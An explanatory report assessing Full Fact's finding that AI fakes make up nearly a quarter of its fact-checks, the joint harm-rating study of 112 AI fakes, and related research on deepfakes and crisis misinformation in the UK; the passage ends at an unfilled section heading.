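# Full Fact's finding that AI fakes make up nearly a quarter of its fact-checks, and how much harm they do

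## What Full Fact reported in October 2026

Full Fact is a British charity that checks claims by politicians, journalists and social media users, and publishes a verdict on each. On 5 October 2026 it reported that false content made with AI now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. The figure appeared in *What's the harm?* (2026), a short comment article by Joseph O'Leary, the charity's training manager.

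The article also introduced a study in which Full Fact and the University of Westminster gathered 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered false content and rated how much harm each could do. They judged that 46 of them, or 41.1%, had a real potential to cause or contribute to some specific serious consequence. The ratings come from their joint report, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*.

The two findings cover different sets of items. The quarter is a share of Full Fact's fact-checks, while the 112 items are examples from January 2025 to March 2026, which the joint report describes as a snapshot that leaves much out. The article's summary line goes straight from the quarter to the question of how many of "these pieces" actually cause harm, as if the 112 items were the quarter. Because the sets differ, multiplying the two percentages doesn't show that about a tenth of Full Fact's checks deal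 with harmful AI fakes.

### What counts as an AI fake

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who shares it. Much of it is honest error. Politicians and journalists often confuse the number of patients on NHS waiting lists with the number of cases, which is higher because one patient can be waiting for several treatments. Full Fact (2025) had seen this mistake well over 50 times. Disinformation is false or misleading information made or spread to deceive. A clear case is the AI videos that impersonated real doctors, using their faces to sell health products. The charity's journalist Leo Benedictus exposed them in December 2025, and Full Fact recounted the case in its annual review.

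Those videos were also AI fakes, a term that covers both AI-generated and AI-altered content. AI-generated content is made entirely by an AI tool, like the clip in Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026), in which a woman seems to demand an end to Sunday-morning church bells because the noise disturbs Muslims. AI-altered content starts from something real. For instance, Full Fact found that someone had used AI and an old image to make a video of an attack on a group of people with an anti-fascist flag.

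A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. One viral video that Full Fact checked made it look as though Elon Musk had recently said that over a billion people could die by 2030 because of water shortages. (The charity uses the word more loosely at times, and called the flag video a deepfake too.)

Many fakes are made without AI. In 2025, a photograph circulated of the Labour MP Nadia Whittome holding a placard that read "rapists welcome". The original placard read "refugees welcome". Full Fact listed the photograph with edited photos, separately from the items it thought were likely to be AI.

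The joint study also includes false statements by chatbots, which most people would not call fakes. Unlike the other cases, these don't require anyone to make or post anything, because the user asks a question and gets a wrong answer. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) describes a case from November 2025, when Grok, the chatbot on X, and the AI summaries in Google Lens, an image search tool, both presented fake imagery as real pictures of an attack on a train at Huntingdon. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation in reply to questions about fakes and false claims then circulating, in some cases after the charity had published its own check.

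### How exact the "quarter" is

The exact percentage behind the first finding, "nearly a quarter", is unclear. So are the period it covers, the rule for deciding which checks count as AI checks, and whether chatbot errors are included.

The number of articles behind the figure could vary a good deal depending on which total Full Fact used. Its annual review lists 643 fact checks for 2025 and, separately, 196 explainers and blog posts. A quarter of the fact checks alone would be about 160 articles, and a quarter of everything would be about 210. "Everything we fact check" presumably means the smaller total, but that is a guess, and the period may not be 2025.

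Deciding which checks count as AI fakes also takes some judgement. Full Fact keeps a topic page for claims "fully or partially generated by AI", and some recent entries are hard to classify. One is a clip of the philosopher Hannah Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism. She never gave that lecture on film, but the words paraphrase her published work. Another check covered supposed footage of attacks on Riyadh airport, some of it AI-generated and some of it an old video of Dubai airport. Someone counting strictly might leave out the first check and count the second as half.

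Fact-checkers cannot always tell whether AI was involved. They look for visual glitches, such as a wrongly drawn St George's Cross on a flag, and for oddities in the sound. They also use SynthID, a hidden marker that Google's tools put into the material they produce. In 2025 a video circulated in which the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, appeared to say that some claims against Jimmy Savile, the late broadcaster and sexual abuser, "felt slightly frivolous". Full Fact established that the video was not genuine but said only that it was likely AI, and acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to be sure of the origin of an image or video.

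The figure is rough, but the increase in AI fakes is probably real, because it went against Full Fact's own forecast. Early in 2025 the charity predicted that AI would be a relatively small part of that year's misinformation. By December its editor, Steve Nowottny, was calling generative AI "absolutely routine" in the team's checks, though he made clear that this was an impression and not a rigorous count.

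### The joint study and its funding

The second finding is much better defined. The report gives the number of items, the dates, and the method, which is a set of questions called the harm-risk model that Peter Cunliffe-Jones developed in a four-year research project. It also puts the combined audience for the 112 items at tens of millions of views in the UK. The 41.1% is the proportion of items that the assessors thought could do specific harm, or already had, not a count of injuries, riots or losses.

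The report carries the label "AISI Challenge Fund". AISI is the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and the Challenge Fund is its grant scheme for outside researchers. It is unclear how much the fund paid for this work and which of the two partners received the money. Full Fact's *Funding* does not list the institute among donors of more than £25,000 in 2025. Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* also rules out charitable donations from government, but a research grant may well fall outside the policy's definition of those. The money could also have gone to the university or arrived in 2026.

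In 2025, Full Fact was urging the British authorities to do more about misinformation, DIGIT reported, partly because the institute had shifted its focus from misinformation to national security.

### Who Full Fact is and who pays for it

Full Fact was founded in 2009, according to BusinessCloud, and is based in London. It began checking facts in 2010, according to Mevan Babakar, then its head of automated fact-checking, in Facebook's *Automation Plus Expert Journalism* (2019). Its board of trustees includes supporters of Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions* says the chief executive, not the board, is responsible for daily editorial decisions.

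Besides checking claims, the charity presses politicians and newspapers for corrections, builds AI software for other fact-checkers and campaigns for new laws. In its June 2026 annual report, Full Fact (2026) called for rules on deepfakes, consistent labels on AI-generated content and a national unit to deal with information threats. These aims give it a stake in how serious AI fakes look. That is a good reason to want its counting rule published, though it does not make the count wrong.

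Full Fact's income in 2025 was £3,054,478. Thousands of individual donors gave £426,692 of that, including tax relief. The largest payment from an institution was £342,712 from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for fact-checking. The Mohn Westlake Foundation gave £250,000. According to Full Fact, funders have no say in what it publishes.

Google used to matter more than any of them. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that Google provided over £1 million in 2024, more than a third of the charity's income. In October 2025 Full Fact announced that Google had cut or not renewed all of this funding. The charity then shed 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt that Full Fact was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier. This matters for the October 2026 figure because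 the AI share of a shrinking total can rise even if the team checks no more AI fakes than before.

### How the team finds and chooses claims

Full Fact's team starts the day by looking for claims to check. One person follows senior politicians' morning broadcast interviews, while others work through newspapers, websites and social media on a weekly rota. *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*, a Full Fact journalist's account of the job, says the rota includes X and the Meta Content Library, a database of public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The team pools what it has found, and at a 9.45 meeting the editor chooses which claims to check. Each draft goes back and forth between the writer and a reviewer, and then a subeditor.

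Full Fact's AI tools help it search news articles, social media posts and transcripts of television, radio and podcasts. They pick out checkable statements and match them against claims the charity has already checked. During the 2024 general election campaign, they processed over 136 million words. Andy Dudfield, the charity's head of AI, told a journalism festival in April 2025 that they were detecting perhaps half a million checkable things a day, News Machines reported. The newsroom publishes fewer than two fact checks a day. Most of the detected statements are presumably true or too trivial to check, but the gap still shows how much depends on human choice.

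These tools work mainly on words. They would probably miss a fake video without a revealing caption, so staff seem more likely to find AI fakes by searching social media themselves.

Full Fact's *How we fact check* puts potential harm first in choosing which claims to check. The fuller account from April 2025 describes choosing as "not an exact science" and adds that a claim is more likely to be picked if a prominent person made it, or if it is recurring, going viral, new or related to breaking news. A convincing AI video can easily meet several of these criteria. The figure of nearly a quarter is therefore the share of AI fakes among claims that editors thought worth checking, not among everything people see.

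One more consideration on that list is whether the team can check the claim under its partnership with Meta.

### Meta's fact-checking programme

Facebook set up the programme in 2016, after accusations that it had spread false stories around Donald Trump's first election (Lacourt, 2025, *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*). Its partners are outside organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body. Users flag posts they think are false, and Meta passes them to a partner in the relevant country (Maher, 2025, *Meta fact-checking partner calls end of scheme ‘a backwards step’*). Partners can also look for posts themselves. The partner investigates, publishes an article and rates the post, and Meta then labels the post and points users to the article. Frankel stresses that the aim is to make people stop and think, and that Full Fact does not take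 posts down.

Full Fact joined Meta's scheme in January 2019 and checks images, videos and articles under it. Meta pays the charity according to how much checking it does. Full Fact therefore has a financial reason, as well as editorial ones, to check viral posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. That may raise the AI share of its work, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The programme's future is in doubt. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by partners in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. Full Fact's chief executive objected the same day in *Full Fact responds to Meta ending support for US fact checkers* (Morris, 2025). Morris argued that shutting fact-checkers out would not help to counter misinformation, and said European fact-checkers would be watching closely.

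Meta's fact-checking scheme has so far survived in the UK. Full Fact called the scheme's long-term future uncertain in spring 2025, and in June 2026 Tobitt reported that Meta was still running it outside the United States and still funding the charity. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. It gave no timeline, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes are not an adequate substitute, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work.

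Evidence from the US suggests that Community Notes and professional fact-checkers cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found a corrective note on 3.0% of them. The equivalent rate on X was 20.5%. Meta replied that its system is still young, and that it already puts notes on twice as many posts a day as it labelled under its old US fact-checking programme. That is consistent with the low rate on Instagram if most notes go on posts that AFP did not check.

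Meta has announced no such change for the UK. If Meta made one, Full Fact would lose about a ninth of its 2025 income and its most direct way of reaching people who have just seen a fake. The mix of claims it checks, and so the share involving AI, would probably change too, even if the number of fakes online did not.

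## How the study rated harm and what it found

Full Fact and the University of Westminster used Cunliffe-Jones's harm-risk model to rate their 112 items, because a count of AI fakes doesn't show how much harm each one could do. A fake doctor recommending a useless drug, for example, is far more likely to put someone in hospital than a fake photograph of a snowstorm.

### Where the model comes from

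The model's questions come from *Fake News* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2025), a book about misinformation in general. Cunliffe-Jones reviewed 250 inaccurate or misleading claims that had circulated in Africa. Some had caused or contributed to harm, while others that looked much the same had not. Cunliffe-Jones used the differences between the two groups to create a test for new claims.

The author, Cunliffe-Jones, was a reporter and editor at the news agency AFP from 1990 to 2016, founded Africa Check, Africa's first fact-checking organisation, in 2012, and sat on the advisory board of the International Fact-Checking Network until 2024.

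The model uses a narrow definition of harm, which *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) gives as a substantive injury to the interests of a person, a group or society that others can objectively verify. This includes damage to physical health, violence, distorted public policy and losses to a business or the economy. Being misled does not count by itself, so someone who believes a fake video for a week and then forgets it has suffered no harm in this sense. A passing burst of anger or alarm does not count either.

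A claim also has to pass a two-part test, which Cunliffe-Jones calls a dual key. Earlier research must show that claims of the same type have contributed to such harm, and evidence about this claim, its audience and its context must show that the conditions for harm exist now. For false cures, the earlier research includes a study of Tanzanians with HIV who followed their antiretroviral treatment less closely when they sought a cure from a healer.

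This rule stops raters from calling a fake dangerous just because they can imagine a disaster. But because it relies on past cases, a rater who follows it strictly will miss any new kind of harm that AI makes possible.

### Is the understanding substantively false?

The rater first asks what people would wrongly believe if they accepted the claim. Cunliffe-Jones gives the example of a news report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash. The report is only narrowly inaccurate, because readers still learn correctly that a plane crashed, why, and how many people died. A report that a healthy person has died, or one that names the wrong winner of an election, is substantively false, as is a set of true facts arranged in a way that misleads.

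The test applies to what the audience comes away believing, not to how the content was made, so an entirely synthetic video can be only narrowly inaccurate. The fake Hannah Arendt lecture is a borderline case because viewers mistake the film for a real one but get a fair idea of what she thought.

If a claim is only narrowly inaccurate, the rater assesses it no further and records no potential for specific harm. A substantively false claim adds to people's reasons to distrust information, at what Cunliffe-Jones calls "a tiny incremental level". The AI study's term for this is a broad disinformation effect, although the effect doesn't require any intention to deceive. Raters infer it from the falsity of the content and don't survey viewers to see whether their trust has fallen.

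### Do enough people believe it?

How many believers are "enough" to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. A patient who gives up an effective drug for a fake cure can die even if nobody else believes in the cure. Violence can also take only one believer. In 2016, many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which held that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, and one of them attacked the restaurant.

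Elections are different because the result depends on a margin. If a candidate is on course to win by 4,000 votes, a fake that changes 50 minds won't change who wins. It would have to move more than 2,000 voters from the leader to the runner-up, or keep more than 4,000 of the leader's supporters at home. A boycott also needs thousands of people to make much difference to a large company's profits.

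View counts are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a fake is. A false cure seen by 300 seriously ill people may do more harm than a political fake seen by three million people who have already made up their minds.

To judge belief, raters look at how far a claim has spread, what people write or say in response, and any sign that they have acted on it. Cunliffe-Jones describes online reactions as reliable indicators of belief, but the study cited for this is about predicting people's private traits from their digital records. It does not show that someone who leaves an angry comment under a video believes the video. The comment could be a joke, or come from someone who would have been angry anyway.

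If there are too few reactions to go on, raters can check whether the claim has features that tend to make people believe things, such as being plausible, easy to take in, familiar or emotive, fitting a story people already know, or seeming to come from a credible source. A realistic video of a trusted public figure has several of these features.

False claims can sometimes cause harm even when nobody believes them. Clickbait can spread a computer virus to people who merely click, and a false number can enter a bureaucratic procedure without anyone thinking about it. False claims can also damage the mental health of someone who has already been through a trauma. This matters for deepfakes because the person shown always knows the truth but may still suffer.

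### Can believers act on it, and do they want to?

For a false claim to cause harm, the people who believe it must also be able and motivated to act on it. A patient who believes that a drug is poisonous can stop taking it immediately, while someone in Brazil who believes a lie about a British candidate can't vote in the British election.

Capacity can depend on a person's power as well as their circumstances. Cunliffe-Jones argues in the book that misinformation can do as much damage when it affects policymakers as when it affects the public. For example, a misled health minister could change the treatment of thousands of patients who never saw the false claim.

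If capacity and motivation are both present, harm could follow directly. If not, the rater asks whether they might develop as people repeatedly see the same claim or similar ones, which is the cumulative effect. A single fake about wind farms probably won't change anyone's vote, but years of them might turn enough people against a policy for a government to drop it. A claim can be rated as having "substantive potential" by either route, so it doesn't have to be dangerous by itself.

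### Two invented claims

Two invented examples show how the questions fit together. Neither comes from the study.

The harmless example is an AI video of a seal asleep on the steps of a seaside town hall. Half a million people watch it, and most of the comments suggest that viewers believe it. Their understanding is substantively false, since there was no seal, so the video has a broad disinformation effect. The rater then has to name a consequence, and the only one is minor: a few people might waste an afternoon going to look for the seal. The rater therefore gives the video a rating of little or no potential for harm.

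The dangerous example is an AI video in which a well-known specialist appears to tell people with type 1 diabetes to replace their insulin with a herbal tea. It has only 900 views, but patients need insulin to live, so harm could result if even one of them believes it. Two commenters say they have ordered the tea. Patients are able to act on the claim because they usually inject their own insulin and can stop without asking anyone, and they have a motive because few people enjoy the injections. Past research on false cures meets the other condition for rating the video as having substantive potential for direct harm, even if the claim is not repeated.

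If the same seal video had a caption saying that a named council officer had ordered someone to shoot the animal, the rater would have to consider abuse of a real person, which one furious believer might be enough to cause. The rating would then depend on the tone of the comments, the officer's circumstances and the rater's judgement.

### The 2024 trial

Fact-checkers had tried out the model before the AI study. For six months in 2024, Cunliffe-Jones worked with Cayley Clifford of Africa Check, Estelle Péard of AFP and Joseph O'Leary of Full Fact, who later wrote the October 2026 article. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, from Westminster's media research institute, CAMRI, explains the two tools they built.

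The first tool has seven questions that help a team choose what to check. Nobody has yet established whether the claim is false, so the team gives provisional answers about whether it could do specific harm if it is. The tool also allows for other reasons to check a claim. For instance, a viral but harmless fake can be useful for teaching people how to recognise fakes.

The second tool has 14 questions, which the team answers after finishing the fact-check. The answers give a clearer verdict on harm and record who might suffer, who made the claim, how it reached people and whether others are repeating it. The team also has to explain how the harm would happen. "Effects on health" is too vague, but a researcher could later look for a fall in the use of an effective medicine because people misunderstand it.

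The participants examined 100 false claims in the trial. Elohim Monard Rivas and Naomi Mine, doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, then assessed the trial. They found that the first tool made users think harder before pursuing a claim and helped them notice harmful scenarios they had first missed. It also let users drop low-risk claims quickly. The researchers' main worry was that different people and organisations would struggle to apply such a complex model consistently. They called for changes to the tools, more training and independent review of the data.

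This is good evidence that the model is useful in a newsroom, but it doesn't show that the model forecasts harm correctly. CAMRI reports that authorities in France and the UK were investigating the consequences of two claims that the trial had rated as having potential. That is encouraging, though the investigations may find nothing.

Most of the people who have worked with the model so far are connected to it. Cunliffe-Jones founded one of the three organisations in the trial and spent 26 years at another, and the third is Westminster's partner in the AI study. Cunliffe-Jones discloses early funding from Facebook's and Google's journalism programmes and from Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, and says none of them influenced the research. Google's programme also supported one of the 2024 trials.

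### What the 112 items showed

Full Fact and Westminster judged that 94 of the 112 items (83.9%) created a substantively false or misleading understanding. The other 18 (16.1%) were only narrowly inaccurate. They also judged that 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause specific harm, while 66 (58.9%) had little or none.

A narrowly inaccurate claim can't go past the first question, so the 18 narrowly inaccurate items should all be among the 66 with little or no potential for specific harm. That leaves 48 items in that group that were substantively false. Since 46 other substantively false items were rated as potentially harmful, the split was almost even, and knowing that an AI fake is substantively false is little help in judging whether it is dangerous.

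Full Fact and Westminster also argue, based on the 94 false items, that more than four in five items gave the public further reason to distrust information, which could have significant effects for society. Cunliffe-Jones says any one claim contributes only a tiny amount to that distrust. They could both be right if there are enough false claims, but counting 94 false items doesn't measure how much trust was lost.

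The potential harms fall into eight fields. Four of them involve fairly direct injury:

- serious social unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse bad enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial losses from online scams and hoaxes
- damage to individual or public health

The other four work through people's attitudes, or through how they deal with institutions:

- engagement with the police and the justice system
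- attitudes to climate issues that affect public policy
- susceptibility to conspiracy theories that could cause harm
- social and political attitudes that influence events

The second list doesn't fit well with the model's own definition, under which a false understanding is not yet a harm. These attitudes count only because they might lead to harm. That link is especially indirect and uncertain for conspiracy theories, since a fake may make people more open to a theory, and the theory may then lead one of them to do something harmful.

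The eight fields aren't fixed, and another study could have more or fewer. The 2024 trial also produced eight fields, but they included business and the economy, which isn't on the AI study's list. CAMRI points out that the fields reflect where and when the claims circulated, and the trial took place in Africa and Europe during election campaigns.

The study also sorted the possible outcomes by who would be affected.

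| Who could be affected | Outcomes | Share of outcomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific person | 1 | 1.7% | Targeted abuse |
| Individuals from no particular group | 8 | 13.8% | Losses to scams, harm from false health treatments |
| Members of a particular group or community | 10 | 17.2% | Abuse of Jews, Muslims, police officers or trans people |
| A large part or the whole of society | 39 | 67.2% | Social unrest, changed political attitudes, weaker climate policy |

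These add up to 58 outcomes, 12 more than the 46 items with substantive potential, so some items must have had more than one possible outcome. If each of the 46 had at least one, at most 12 had more than one.

Two-thirds of the outcomes concern a large part or the whole of society, but the share of items with such an outcome may differ. The other 19 outcomes are smaller in scale, so at most 19 of the 46 items can lack a society-wide outcome. Between 27 and 39 items therefore have one.

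The table shows how many people might be affected, which can be very different from how many have to act. For example, one arsonist can frighten a whole town. But shifting political attitudes or climate policy takes a great many believers and probably years of repetition, so the biggest category in the results includes many of the claims that are hardest to check.

### Does a rating predict real harm?

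The 46 items are not confirmed cases of harm, so the value of the result depends on how well the ratings predict harm. Cunliffe-Jones defends trying to predict harm by comparing it to weather forecasting. In 1972 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that forecasters lacked a good model and good data, and couldn't know which butterfly's wings might set off a distant tornado. Forecasts have since improved greatly because the models and the data got better. Cunliffe-Jones concedes that human behaviour can depend on even more variables than the weather, but thinks the trials show early promise.

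The comparison with weather forecasting is fair, but the model's ratings can't be tested the way forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on hundreds of days, it should rain on about 30% of them, and if it rains on 60%, something is wrong with the forecasts. "Substantive potential" has no number attached. If none of the 46 items with that rating led to anything, a defender could say that each of them might have, and if one of the 66 rated "very limited" ended in a riot, a defender could say that very limited potential is more than none.

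A proper test would require raters to make specific predictions in advance, such as at least one documented attack or one hospital admission within six months. Researchers who did not know the ratings would then follow up all 112 items, including the 66, so that they could find harms the raters had missed. The Wisconsin researchers similarly asked for a full record that included the claims rated harmless. Cunliffe-Jones wants independent researchers to compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and in July 2026 was still describing this as a goal.

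Even that test would have problems, because a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If Full Fact publishes a check on a fake cure and patients read it in time, nobody gets hurt, and the original rating looks like a false alarm. The causes of real events are also hard to separate. Full Fact gives the aftermath of the Southport stabbings in summer 2024 as a case in which misinformation did harm. Riots followed within days, but the rioters had other motives too, and no one can know what would have happened without the false claims.

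Cumulative effects are even harder to test. A person's view of climate policy might reflect hundreds of posts, some of them true, plus conversations, energy bills and the weather. Nobody can determine what that person would have thought without seeing one particular fake. The tools do record whether people are repeating a claim, but repetition shows that people were exposed to it, not that it changed their minds. Experiments can measure some changes of mind, usually over short periods. The category could also become too broad, since almost any falsehood on a heated subject could contribute to a cumulative effect if people repeated it often enough.

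Different raters might also reach different verdicts. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) calls the judgement of which claims are worth checking "subjective, and even personal". Rating harm against written criteria should be more consistent, but raters still have to guess what strangers believe and what they might do about it. Small disagreements would change the headline figure considerably, because each item is worth almost a percentage point. A stricter team that rejected ten of the 46 would have reported 32%, and a more lenient one that added ten would have reported 50%.

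The usual way to check consistency is to have two people rate the same items separately and see how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can overstate consistency, because some matches happen by chance. Two people who ignored the content and rated 41% of items harmful at random would still agree on about 52% of them (0.41² + 0.59²). Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With this mix of ratings, two people who agreed on 80% of items would score about 0.59, which is decent but still reflects substantial disagreement. Cunliffe-Jones accepts that consistency is a challenge and wants more experts, from different disciplines and countries, to examine both the criteria and how people apply them.

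The study also has no comparison group, because it rated only AI content. Testing whether AI makes misinformation more dangerous would require the same raters to judge a matching set of ordinary false claims, such as doctored photographs and misleading statistics. If 41% of those also had substantive potential for harm, AI would be adding to the amount of misinformation without making the typical item more harmful.

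### Why multiplying the two percentages fails

Multiplying nearly a quarter by 41.1% gives the share of Full Fact's checks that deal with potentially harmful AI fakes only if such fakes are equally common in Full Fact's checks on AI fakes and in the study. Suppose, using invented totals, that Full Fact has published 800 fact-checks, 200 of them on AI fakes, and that all 112 items in the study come from those 200. Raters found substantive potential for harm in 46 of the 112, and no one has rated the other 88 fakes. If none of the 88 could do harm, potentially harmful AI fakes make up 46 of the 800 checks, or about 6%. If all of them could, the figure is 134 of 800, or about 17%. This range also assumes that every item in the study comes from Full Fact's checks, which may not be true.

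Full Fact and Westminster present their 112 items as examples of some of the potential effects, and don't call them a random sample. If researchers pick examples to illustrate different effects, the proportion that turn out to be harmful depends on which ones they pick. If the items had been drawn at random from a large pool, the true share of harmful items would probably lie within about nine percentage points of 41.1%.

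The dates don't match well either. The study stops at the end of March 2026, while Full Fact's October article describes what makes up its work "now". The tools and the people using them may have changed in those six months.

Even if the sum were done correctly, it would apply only to Full Fact's fact-checks. Its editors consider potential harm when they choose claims, so potentially harmful fakes are probably more common among the AI fakes it checks than among all AI fakes online.

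### Defending harmless speech

The study rated 66 items as having little or no potential for harm. This is fairly good evidence that it did not find danger everywhere, even though Full Fact campaigns for rules on deepfakes. The model lets raters stop assessing an item at several points, and they did so in most cases.

Cunliffe-Jones regards this as part of the model's purpose, and the book's subtitle mentions "defending free speech". CAMRI suggests that media freedom advocates could use the ratings to resist over-regulation. If a government proposed to ban all AI-altered political videos, for example, opponents of the ban could collect cases where such videos misled nobody about anything important, or misled people without consequence, and argue for a narrower law aimed at scams, false cures and incitement.

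However, this argument depends on the ratings being accurate. If raters can't yet show that the items they call dangerous lead to harm, they can't show that the others are safe either. Cunliffe-Jones limits the free-speech defence to content that raters can "robustly" identify as having no substantive potential to cause harm, and a single team's judgement of "very limited" potential may not meet that standard. Ratings can also go out of date. For example, someone could repost the invented seal video next year with the council officer's name on it.

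## The view that AI fakes are a serious and growing harm

People who study AI fakes disagree about how much damage the fakes do. Full Fact and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) are among the most worried in Britain. CETaS is a research group at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

Proponents of this view first argue that AI has made fakes cheap and easy to produce. To show a prime minister announcing a curfew, a hoaxer once needed an impersonator and some editing skill, but now needs only a text-to-speech tool and an old press conference clip. "The barrier to entry has collapsed," Sam Stockwell of CETaS told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). A hoaxer can therefore post fifty fakes and needs only one to go viral.

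Platforms also reward popular posts, sometimes with money. Stockwell describes a "shadow influencer" economy, in which people post xenophobic or anti-establishment material because it draws the most attention, whatever their own politics. Flattering posts seem to draw attention too. Full Fact found Facebook flooded with AI pictures and invented, heart-warming stories about politicians. Under one, a reader predicted that many people would vote for someone who showed compassion to animals. Meta removed some of the busiest accounts after Full Fact investigated.

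Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 from October 2025. The rise is steep, but perhaps not steady. Full Fact says it published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month. If October's output was typical, AI was involved in about 43% of that month's pieces. That is well above the share of nearly a quarter that the charity reported a year later, though the later figure may cover a longer period. One reason for the October total was a run of videos about invented government rules, which often used AI, so a single common type of video can apparently change the figure a lot.

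Full Fact and Westminster state in their joint report that more people in the UK are exposed to more AI-made falsehoods than ever before. This is very likely true, because the tools have become better and far more popular. But their 112 examples can't show it, because the study didn't compare exposure at two dates. The Independent's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'* (2026) reported that around 16.5 million UK adults, almost one in three, came across political deepfakes in the month before May's local elections, though many of them may have recognised the fakes.

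In October, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the communications regulator, Ofcom, collected warnings from senior officials and MPs. The head of MI6 has spoken of disinformation manipulating how people understand each other, and a Commons committee has called disinformation and foreign interference an "existential threat". These warnings concern disinformation in general, much of it from hostile states, so they support claims about AI only indirectly.

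### What CETaS found about crises

CETaS's main contribution is *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, which Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald published on 11 February 2026. It deals with the hours and days after a terrorist attack, a riot or a missile strike, when the public wants facts and the authorities have few. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident involving AI. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI "information threats" had played a role.

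In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell (2026) explains how AI plays a part in each stage of a rumour. First, someone uses AI to make fake evidence or inflammatory material. Automated news sites and networks of bot accounts then spread it. Finally, people ask a chatbot what is going on, and it searches the internet and repeats claims from viral posts.

After the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, for example, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network shared a deepfake image in which a survivor appeared to be faking injuries. The image drew more than 10 million views and fed an antisemitic theory that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack. Grok also described a deepfake image of the shooting as authentic, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*.

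The 15 crises are good evidence that AI fakes now turn up regularly after major incidents, but much weaker evidence that AI made those incidents worse. "Played a role" can cover anything from a deepfake with millions of views to a chatbot's mistake about an airport. And because CETaS was looking for crises that involved AI, its list can't show how many crises didn't involve it.

CETaS did this work under a grants programme of the AI Security Institute, as Stockwell disclosed in *Meta Oversight Board* (2025). The Full Fact and Westminster study also lists the institute's Challenge Fund. Two of the main British studies on this side are therefore linked to the same funder. This makes them less independent of each other than they look, though it doesn't make their facts wrong.

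The individual cases are a better test of the argument, because it is possible to ask of each one what actually happened afterwards.

### Invented curfews and taxes

In late July 2025 Full Fact began to see videos about government measures that did not exist. The first warned that from 4 August a system called "enhanced customs monitoring" would flag anyone who left the country more than three times a year, so that officials could check whether their declared income matched their lifestyle. HM Revenue and Customs confirmed it had no such system. Other videos claimed that banks would have to report cash withdrawals over £420, or that a council would fine people £5 for sitting too long on a bench.

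Many of the later videos opened with old press conference footage of Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, while a voice like his announced a policy that would start the next month. The fake policies included an 11pm curfew from 1 December, a 48-hour limit on parking outside your own house and a £500 tax on Christmas decorations. Some were good news, such as a rise in the Christmas Bonus from £10 to £200. The voice usually didn't match Starmer's lips. Full Fact strongly suspected that it was AI-generated, but said it could have been an impersonator's.

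The videos reached many people. Full Fact's first investigation, *Revealed* (September 2025), counted 313,666 shares of 47 posts. Three months later, its *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025) reported on at least 45 further claims, with at least 163,000 shares between them. The misleading videos on four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts had over 8.4 million views. That total counts people once for each video they watched, but it leaves out every other account. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found an apparent network of 73 TikTok accounts, with nearly a million followers in total, posting thousands of Starmer deepfakes.

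The people running the accounts probably benefited. TikTok's rewards programme is open to creators with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and many of the accounts met both conditions. NewsGuard also thought the network was after money. But nobody has confirmed that the accounts Full Fact studied were paid. Full Fact asked TikTok and Meta whether they had been, and neither gave a clear answer. Meta's rules bar creators from earning money on posts that its fact-checkers have rated false, which would limit the profits if Meta applied the rules promptly.

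After Full Fact got in touch, TikTok banned 14 accounts in September and removed another four by December, but new ones kept appearing. Full Fact checked at least 55 claims of this type between late July and 22 December. If each had its own article, they made up about 7% of the fact checks and related pieces it published in 2025, so a fairly small number of anonymous accounts may have contributed a good deal to the AI share of its work.

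The only documented consequences are views, shares and comments from people who seemed to believe the videos. Neither investigation recorded anyone staying indoors after 11pm. Some fear that people who hear dozens of such announcements will come to see their government as petty and oppressive. This is plausible, but the effect would be very hard to separate from that of real policies they dislike. The most dangerous of these videos may have been those claiming that the government was taking savings above £5,000 to pay off the national debt, because they could frighten savers into withdrawing money immediately.

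### Channel3Now and the Southport attack

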